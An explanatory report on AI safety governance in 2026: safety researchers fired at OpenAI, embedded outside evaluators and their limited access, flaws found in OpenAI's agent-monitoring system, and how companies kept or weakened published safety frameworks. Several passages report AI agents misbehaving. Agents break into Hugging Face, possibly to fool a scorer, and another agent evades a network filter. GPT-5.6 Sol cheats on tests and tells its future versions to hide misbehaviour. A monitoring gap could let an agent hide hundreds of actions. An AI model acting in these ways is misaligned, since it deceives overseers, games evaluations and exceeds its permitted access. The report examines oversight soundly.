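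Greenblatt's position made the rules harder to follow. He began the summer as an outside critic of opaque designs, and METR then hired him as a contractor to help examine the Hugging Face logs, with OpenAI's cooperation. Korbak says he spoke to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's Slack workspace and Signal. Sharing a fact about the attack with Greenblatt could therefore be allowed on one app but a violation on the other, while sharing a fact about Astra's design might have been improper on both.

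OpenAI's concern about model designs is reasonable in itself. Anthropic, which gives METR's staff much wider access, also tells its employees not to share model architectures with them. If one of the three did share such a design, most employers would have dismissed that person. But a company that wants outsiders to believe this happened could name the category of information without revealing the secret, and could give the employees a written reason. The employees say OpenAI did neither.

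The law probably gives the researchers little protection for their outside contacts. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who explained that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private groups or the press. He thought private disclosures probably should not be protected, and withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted properly.

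However, if Korbak or Balesni warned a manager internally that opaque models could lead to a catastrophe, SB 53 might cover that report. They would have to show that the report met the law's threshold and contributed to the dismissal. A court could not decide whether it contributed without learning OpenAI's real reasons, so a lawsuit might reveal more than either side has so far.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. The questions included what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The representatives also asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. As members of the minority party, they can't compel a reply, but from January Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

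### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Both had worked on its "superalignment" team, which studied how people could keep control of AI smarter than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear at the time what they were supposed to have leaked.

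Aschenbrenner later said that he had warned that OpenAI's protection against foreign spies was inadequate, and that he had annoyed management by taking the warning to the board. He said the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. According to him, when he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

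OpenAI at least told Aschenbrenner what he had supposedly done, so outsiders could judge whether the punishment was proportionate. Thezvi points out that this specific explanation made OpenAI look worse. The company may have learned to say less, though employment lawyers usually advise saying little anyway.

The two cases look like a pattern, which has two possible explanations. OpenAI may use its confidentiality rules to get rid of critics, or safety researchers may break those rules more often than other staff because they send drafts to colleagues at nonprofits and universities, as researchers in most fields do. Either way, the employees best placed to warn outsiders are most at risk from an unclear rule.

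### Signing a letter and sharing information

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, current employees of several leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

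Two years earlier, nobody working at OpenAI had signed "Right to Warn" by name. Now hundreds openly told the government that their industry was moving too fast, and they don't appear to have lost their jobs for it. Korbak had also posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is fairly good evidence for OpenAI's claim that it doesn't dismiss people for their opinions.

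But OpenAI had good reasons to tolerate this letter. Dismissing 394 people would have damaged the company badly, and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September. The signatories also revealed nothing confidential and only gave an opinion about the industry's speed. OpenAI's staff seem to have much more freedom to share such opinions than to warn the public about a particular test or model, which requires facts that only insiders have.

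Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and OpenAI denies that they have any reason to be afraid. thezvi argues that OpenAI can't fix this by publicly agreeing with the researchers' letter, because it would have done so whatever it intended. To show that it welcomes criticism, it would have to do something that a company that didn't would be unwilling to do.

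On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that allow them to hold discussions with its researchers and engineers. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Apollo Research, may not publish anything based on those discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An employee could therefore have the company's permission to tell Apollo about an unmonitored test, but the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

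## Outside evaluators working inside the company

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a developer to assess its models and practices. The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 will supply what the company calls "embedded assessors". METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The assessors will see material that OpenAI normally keeps from outsiders, but OpenAI decides how much they see and can keep some of the evidence out of at least two of their reports.

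Developers used to bring in outside reviewers shortly before releasing a model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that this is too late to catch a model misbehaving in training or while the company's staff use it. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, for example, happened during an internal test. Many researchers, including Apollo's, think OpenAI could have avoided it if outsiders had been following its tests from inside the company. They may be right, but OpenAI's staff were following those tests and missed several warning signs.

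### Where the company can shape the result

An assessment begins with a question, such as whether a model tries to deceive its developers. The company gives the evaluators access to some of its models and records, and may let them interview staff. The evaluators write a draft, the company checks it for secrets, and a public version follows. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* followed roughly this order. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and explained how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

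OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes letting outside teams apply their own methods, but to a particular capability. Whoever chooses the question for an evaluation also determines what its report will leave out. For example, a team assigned to find out whether a model can hack has no reason to ask who is monitoring the model while it tries.

When evaluators find no problems, how much that shows depends on what they had access to. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 test runs. Evaluators who read 5,000 runs chosen at random have a 39% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, and with 50,000 runs the chance is above 99%. Neither figure holds if the company picks the runs. Evaluators may also need to know how the model was trained. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that tests whether models resist being switched off, said in TecnoAndroid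 that without this information, outsiders can't tell whether a good score on a shutdown test reflects the model's general behaviour or training aimed at that test.

Evaluators also need time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which relays a *Financial Times* report from April 2025, says OpenAI was giving safety testers days with new models, sometimes less than a week. Testers had six months with GPT-4.

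Interviews help evaluators learn what to look for. For example, an engineer may know that a colleague abandoned a test halfway through, even though that isn't in any document. If the company chooses who speaks to the evaluators, it can leave that engineer out, perhaps without meaning to.

Critics worry most about the final step, the company's review of what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In the approved text, METR still reported that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. OpenAI let this unflattering result through, but readers can't tell whether it removed other material.

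### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let three people investigate the attack: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They are the named contributors to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the magazine Mother Jones, they first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

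Six days was very little time for the amount of material. To read the agents' 70,000 messages in that time, three people working eight hours a day would each have had to read one every seven seconds, and that doesn't include the transcripts.

The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which their report acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote on X that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details. He added that the field lacked good ways of working out what a large group of AI agents is doing. Mother Jones called the investigation "not exactly a complete study", which is fair, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

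The visit still changed what the public knew, because the investigators disputed OpenAI's account of why its agents had broken in. The reason for the break-in affects the remedy. A company that thinks its agents broke in to get the answers to a test can store the answers somewhere safer. If the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer, moving the answers would not remove their reason to break in, and the company has to ask why its training made that worthwhile.

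METR and Redwood ran a separate exercise at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, described in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Each sent one researcher to look for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had since repaired those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

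This is the best evidence so far that embedding works, because two people needed only three weeks to find faults that OpenAI then had to fix. But the public learned little about those faults. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information, and could not independently disclose anything it redacted. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether the researchers never found a particular fault or OpenAI removed it.

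### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-level" access. Altman matched the pledge on 12 September, promising "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report.

Neither phrase is very precise, because employees of the same company can see very different things. A salesperson at an AI developer doesn't need to see the training code, and a company with valuable secrets may keep even its researchers out of each other's projects. METR offered a better definition in October, when it proposed a method for assessing the alignment of unreleased models, meaning whether they pursue what their developers intend. It wanted access to code and infrastructure, including the training code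 and the company's simulation tools, "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Because this standard refers to a particular kind of employee, an outsider could check whether a company has met it.

OpenAI's agreements with its assessors do not meet it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact signed in late September. thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise, and fears that the company is retreating from it. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to admit any.

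### The agreements of November 2026

The four assessors have different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises them, and the assessors' own announcements give more detail. METR's job centres on reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and the developer's software rewards the attempts that score well.

| Assessor | Subject | Material | Main restriction |
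|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls | Relevant code and data, results of training runs, saved versions of models | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal |
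| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, old transcripts, safety cases | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo and Transluce accepted somewhat different conditions.

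| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six people | People whom OpenAI has screened and approved |
| Access to employees | Those OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Those OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
| What OpenAI can keep out of the report | Confidential information, but no finding simply because it is unfavourable; employees' remarks that it won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | Intellectual property and other non-public information; results on internal-only models |
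| Right to describe limits | Can explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Can report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe these limits an essential part of the deal. Apollo can write that it reached a conclusion but is not allowed to show part of the evidence. METR and Redwood did not have this right in the summer. This is a real improvement within a few months, and it does not require OpenAI to reveal any secrets.

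Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a conclusion just because it makes the company look bad. If Apollo found that training had rewarded a model for deceiving its developers, it could say so. OpenAI could still remove the transcripts and training details that proved it if they were confidential, as nearly everything about an unreleased model is. Readers would then have to take Apollo's word for the finding, even if OpenAI disputed it.

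Apollo's access also limits what it can establish. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users. Apollo will examine four claims, one of which is that models have not attempted such subversion during internal use. A single attempt would disprove that claim, but to confirm it Apollo would need to know about all internal use, and its access covers only certain models and periods. At best it can report that it found no attempts in the use it examined.

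Transluce's main restriction applies to the models that outsiders know least about. It will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but if it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in that model, it can't publish the result. Its full findings will still go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

METR has more freedom within its narrower field. OpenAI says METR can set its own priorities for the training run, and can repeatedly search the records and run experiments to bring out bad behaviour. That is better than having to test claims agreed in advance. But OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR will be able to question saved versions of the model, but without the full training code and simulation tools, it may struggle to change the training conditions and see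 whether the misbehaviour goes away. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI hardly counts as outside oversight. Better tools for finding faults in models are useful, but accountability requires someone who will tell others about the faults. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings as the work progresses. According to thezvi, the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

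### Payment, disputes and the next invitation

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

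The assessors avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment, but they still depend on OpenAI for access. An organisation whose purpose is to study frontier models has a strong reason to want to be invited back. METR can test a released model without the developer's help, as it did with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation to test a model that exists only on OpenAI's computers. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment. The two sides haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be negotiating with OpenAI while it writes its first report.

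Nobody has shown that this has made any of the four more lenient towards OpenAI, and METR's published work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests otherwise. Transluce has promised to list the access it was refused, which will also help because readers will be able to see when a company has turned down many requests.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. The dispute can then move up to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The procedure is sensible, but OpenAI still decides on requests for more access. Even a quick appeal uses up much of a six-week pilot; if the committee needed two weeks to decide, Transluce would lose a third of its visit.

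### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's arrangements are harder to judge because it does not appear to have published terms as detailed as those of Apollo or Transluce. TecnoAndroid wrote in November that Anthropic had the idea of embedding evaluators, but that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on it. The second claim is doubtful, since METR's staff have much wider access at Anthropic than at OpenAI. METR's report on the first months of 2026 also drew on an embedded exercise, so the practice is older than the September pledges. OpenAI may have been first only in announcing a formal programme with several assessors.

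If so, Anthropic seems ahead in how much it lets evaluators see, and OpenAI in how much it has let its assessors tell the public about what they can't see. Even with excellent access, evaluators at Anthropic might be unable to publish an embarrassing finding, or they might be free to publish nearly everything. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the terms. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the agreement, with any security details removed.

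Amodei also promised that the access would be permanent, which may matter as much as its breadth. A company can postpone a worrying training run until a six-week visit ends, but it can't postpone all such work indefinitely. Permanent evaluators also learn what normal activity looks like. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. An evaluator visiting for a few weeks would probably find it even harder to recognise unusual activity.

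### Chosen colleagues and no Slack

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots," she said. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved co-workers and had no access to Slack.

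Slack matters because people write things there that they leave out of reports. For example, safety documentation might record that a model passed a test, while a chat from the same week shows that it failed twice before somebody changed the test. An assessor who sees only the documentation would have no reason to ask about the first two attempts.

The approved list also makes it harder for employees to raise concerns. Apollo's team can't have a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the list until OpenAI has been brought in, so an unlisted employee worried about a training run would have to let the company know before telling Apollo anything useful. Few are likely to try after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October following an inquiry into their outside contacts.

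EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot and that Nightingale's researchers doubted whether Apollo could now reach a definitive finding. The article may be describing the original limits, since Apollo had announced in November that its access would be "scoped". The doubt is justified either way, because Apollo can't confirm a claim about all internal use by examining only part of it.

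Mother Jones objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor. Differences in access are easy to defend, since studying the inside of a model requires different tools from reviewing tests, but it's harder to see why an assessor's topic should affect what they may publish.

OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote on X that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

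OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard for this kind of work, but it had more guidance available than its reply suggests. METR had published its proposal a month earlier. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions evaluators need. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also shows that the company itself has written protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI has not given a date by which access will deepen, or a list of what it will add.

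The company's security argument is stronger. Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. METR works with several competing developers, so a careless remark by its staff could be worth a great deal of money to another company. A new employee with full Slack access could also leak secrets, but usually works for one developer at a time and has more to lose.

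This is a better reason for careful controls than for keeping assessors out of Slack altogether. In the summer, METR's and Redwood's researchers read OpenAI's internal code on devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI could let assessors search Slack on the same devices, at least in the channels about the models they are assessing. It could also check their notes for trade secrets before they leave.

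### What a bank examiner can do

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare outside evaluators with bank supervisors. They ask whether the people who check a company are independent of it, "neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it", even when they work in its building. They also ask what those people can do when they disagree with the company. By their definition, control requires somebody who can stop an action while stopping it still helps, so being able to warn, audit or publish is not enough.

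US bank supervision already works this way. The federal Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long assigned examiners to work full-time on each of the largest national banks, often in the bank's own offices. The banks pay for the examiners through fees, which the agency sets and the banks can't withhold after a bad report. Examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, so they don't have to negotiate for each document. Some senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the agency before they can work for a bank they examined. OpenAI's protocols also include cool-off periods.

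Examiners who find a problem usually begin by telling the bank to fix it. If it doesn't, supervisors can issue a formal order, impose fines, restrict the bank's business and ultimately close it. In 2018, the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, forbade Wells Fargo to grow after a series of scandals, including one over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. It lifted the limit in 2025, once it was satisfied with the bank's reforms. In the meantime, Wells Fargo could keep serving customers but had a strong reason to improve.

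OpenAI's assessors have some of this. Transluce and METR take no payment, so in that respect they are at least as independent as the examiners. Transluce can also escalate disputes, ultimately to a committee that can halt a release. But that committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI and owns a large share of it. None of the four assessors appears to have authority to stop a training run, a test or a release. They have no legal right to documents, and OpenAI can decline to renew their agreements.

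Bank examiners' detailed findings are normally secret, which does little harm to their authority because they can give orders. The assessors can't give orders, and publication is nearly their only way to put pressure on OpenAI, so redactions weaken them more than secrecy weakens an examiner. If OpenAI wants to keep more of an assessor's evidence confidential, it has good reason to offer the assessor more power in exchange.

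Authority to stop something is not enough if nobody uses it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, who had seen many of its weaknesses but had not forced it to correct them in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would count such an untested power as "a claim, not a fact", and want companies to show that a stop has been used or tested under independent observation.

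Giving an assessor that power would also have drawbacks. Six people who have known a company for a few weeks could misread a harmless result and halt a training run that costs millions of dollars a day. They might not want the responsibility, because they could face blame for a needless stop or a missed disaster. Most researchers at these organisations trained to study models, but a supervisor also has to decide under pressure with incomplete evidence.

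Bank supervision began without such powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the banks first agreed to it among themselves, and the law made it binding only later. They suggest that AI companies could also start voluntarily, first by publishing who can stop which activities, and then by giving an outsider a contractual power to stop some of them. OpenAI and METR could start with a limited version. For example, if METR found that an agent had evaded monitoring, it could pause that agent's training run for three days while the Safety and Security Committee decided whether to continue. A false alarm would delay work on one model by three days, far less than the two weeks for which OpenAI paused some of its training in August.

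## Published safety commitments and whether they were kept

No outside assessor can halt a training run at OpenAI, so whether one stops depends on the company's own rules. Developers publish most of these rules in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work somewhat to their own disadvantage, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

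### Who writes the rule and who can change it

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised, for example, that if a model could help people create biological weapons, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't get them ready in time, it would pause.

Anthropic wrote this policy and also decided whether a model had met its conditions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy, made the final decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues show in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI has a similar arrangement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders make all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks", and can act without the group. The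 board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse those decisions.

Companies can also amend their frameworks. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but there seems to be no minimum notice period. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them since February. The largest rewrite took effect on the day Anthropic announced it.

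Companies sometimes amend a commitment after failing to meet it. Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. The reason is sensible, but the change also shows how easily a company can loosen a commitment so that what used to breach it now complies.

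A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to defend. On 14 May, shortly before applying its stricter "ASL-3" security standard for the first time, the company amended a footnote so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic called the revision minor and launched Claude Opus 4 under the new wording eight days later.

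### What the compliance studies measure

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangers and protecting the model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed 76% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their co-authors.

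OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, and Apple last with four. The average was 53%.

These scores measure conduct, but only the conduct that companies disclose. They had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, so a company with excellent but secret security gets the same zero as a company with none. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, which can't be right. No company satisfied all three questions on the subject, so even if the other five had satisfied two each, the average would be 21%.)

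Some points were easy to get. Companies that don't make images or audio automatically passed the questions about watermarking them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. No company got the point for helping citizens understand what AI can do.

Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks, not the companies' conduct, against 65 criteria mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect how young the field is.

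A framework's score is weak evidence of whether the company follows it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. xAI also weakened the framework. In February 2025 it committed to outside testing of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted documents. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. Stelling and colleagues found no clear explanation for either company's changes.

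The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers both promises and conduct. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety incidents, whistleblowing and lobbying. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's survival.

The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. The grades are hard to check because each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

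| | What the study scores | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google or Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Disclosed conduct, to December 2024 | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Wording of safety frameworks | 33% | 34% | 20% | 18% |
| Future of Life Institute | Promises and conduct, to June 2026 | C | C+ | C | Not graded |

OpenAI's 83% mostly measures whether it had done something that fits a loosely worded promise, while its 33% mostly measures how precisely it had said what it would do, so the two figures are consistent. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced.

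The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, uses 100 indicators to measure only how much developers disclose about the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use. A company can therefore score well by openly describing poor practices. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall reflects growing secrecy.

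### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new superalignment team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

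Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI said it would continue the work across its other research groups. The four years had not run out, so in theory it could still have kept the commitment. But it does not appear to have published any figures on how much computing power this research received.

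The promise was also smaller than it sounded because the team's 20% was based only on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, OpenAI owed the team 20 units over four years, or five a year if spread evenly. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% to 0.6% by the fourth year, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise.

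OpenAI never said publicly how it would count the 20% of computing power, and nobody outside the company was responsible for checking. The two people with the best claim to that computing power were OpenAI employees, who could complain or leave when they didn't get it.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In its policy, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language on 24 February 2026. Unlike OpenAI with its computing promise, Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length.

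Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

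Anthropic's second reason was that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. The third was that one company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

A worry about competitors was behind all three. Anthropic argued that if it paused and others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

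Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. This was becoming a practical concern by 10 February, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult". Reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, but Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after its decision on Opus 4.6.

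Although the timing of the rewrite looks bad, Holden Karnofsky, who led it, had been pushing for it for about a year. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match better ones at other companies if the cost is comparable.

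The old pledge was weaker than many people believed. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct that impression.

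They were unhappy with the rewrite at first but came to prefer honesty about the constraints to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also thinks that breaking a commitment officially shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. But the rewrite gave up a way to alert governments, which, as Williams and Freund point out, take more notice when a company stops selling its best model because it is too dangerous than when it publishes a risk report. Anthropic also still mostly sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

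Anthropic has since strengthened one part of the policy. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### When developers stopped

The two companies interrupted or restricted their work several times between August and September 2026.

| Decision | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | An incident: the Hugging Face attack |
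| Anthropic stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | An incident: its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking functions | A prior rule in its safety framework |
| OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An incident: an agent got around a network filter during training |
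| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own safety tests |

The restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a company following a rule it had already written. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for models that can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards for such models during development as well as before release. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work that didn't meet its tighter controls. It confirmed the classification on 1 September. Only a small group of testers got the full hacking functions, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

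The restrictions cost OpenAI some business with security firms, which have legitimate uses for the restricted functions. But OpenAI could still sell the rest of the model, and it plans to relax the restrictions for more customers. It also had a commercial reason to be careful, since it would have been very bad for the company if customers had used Astra to attack somebody.

The August pause was a response to the Hugging Face attack. An outsider helped bring about the pause, because Hugging Face had reported the intrusion first. The pause appears to have done OpenAI little commercial harm, since the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, only six days after the largest run could start.

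The September pause was broader. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other work in which its best models could use tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision to the company.

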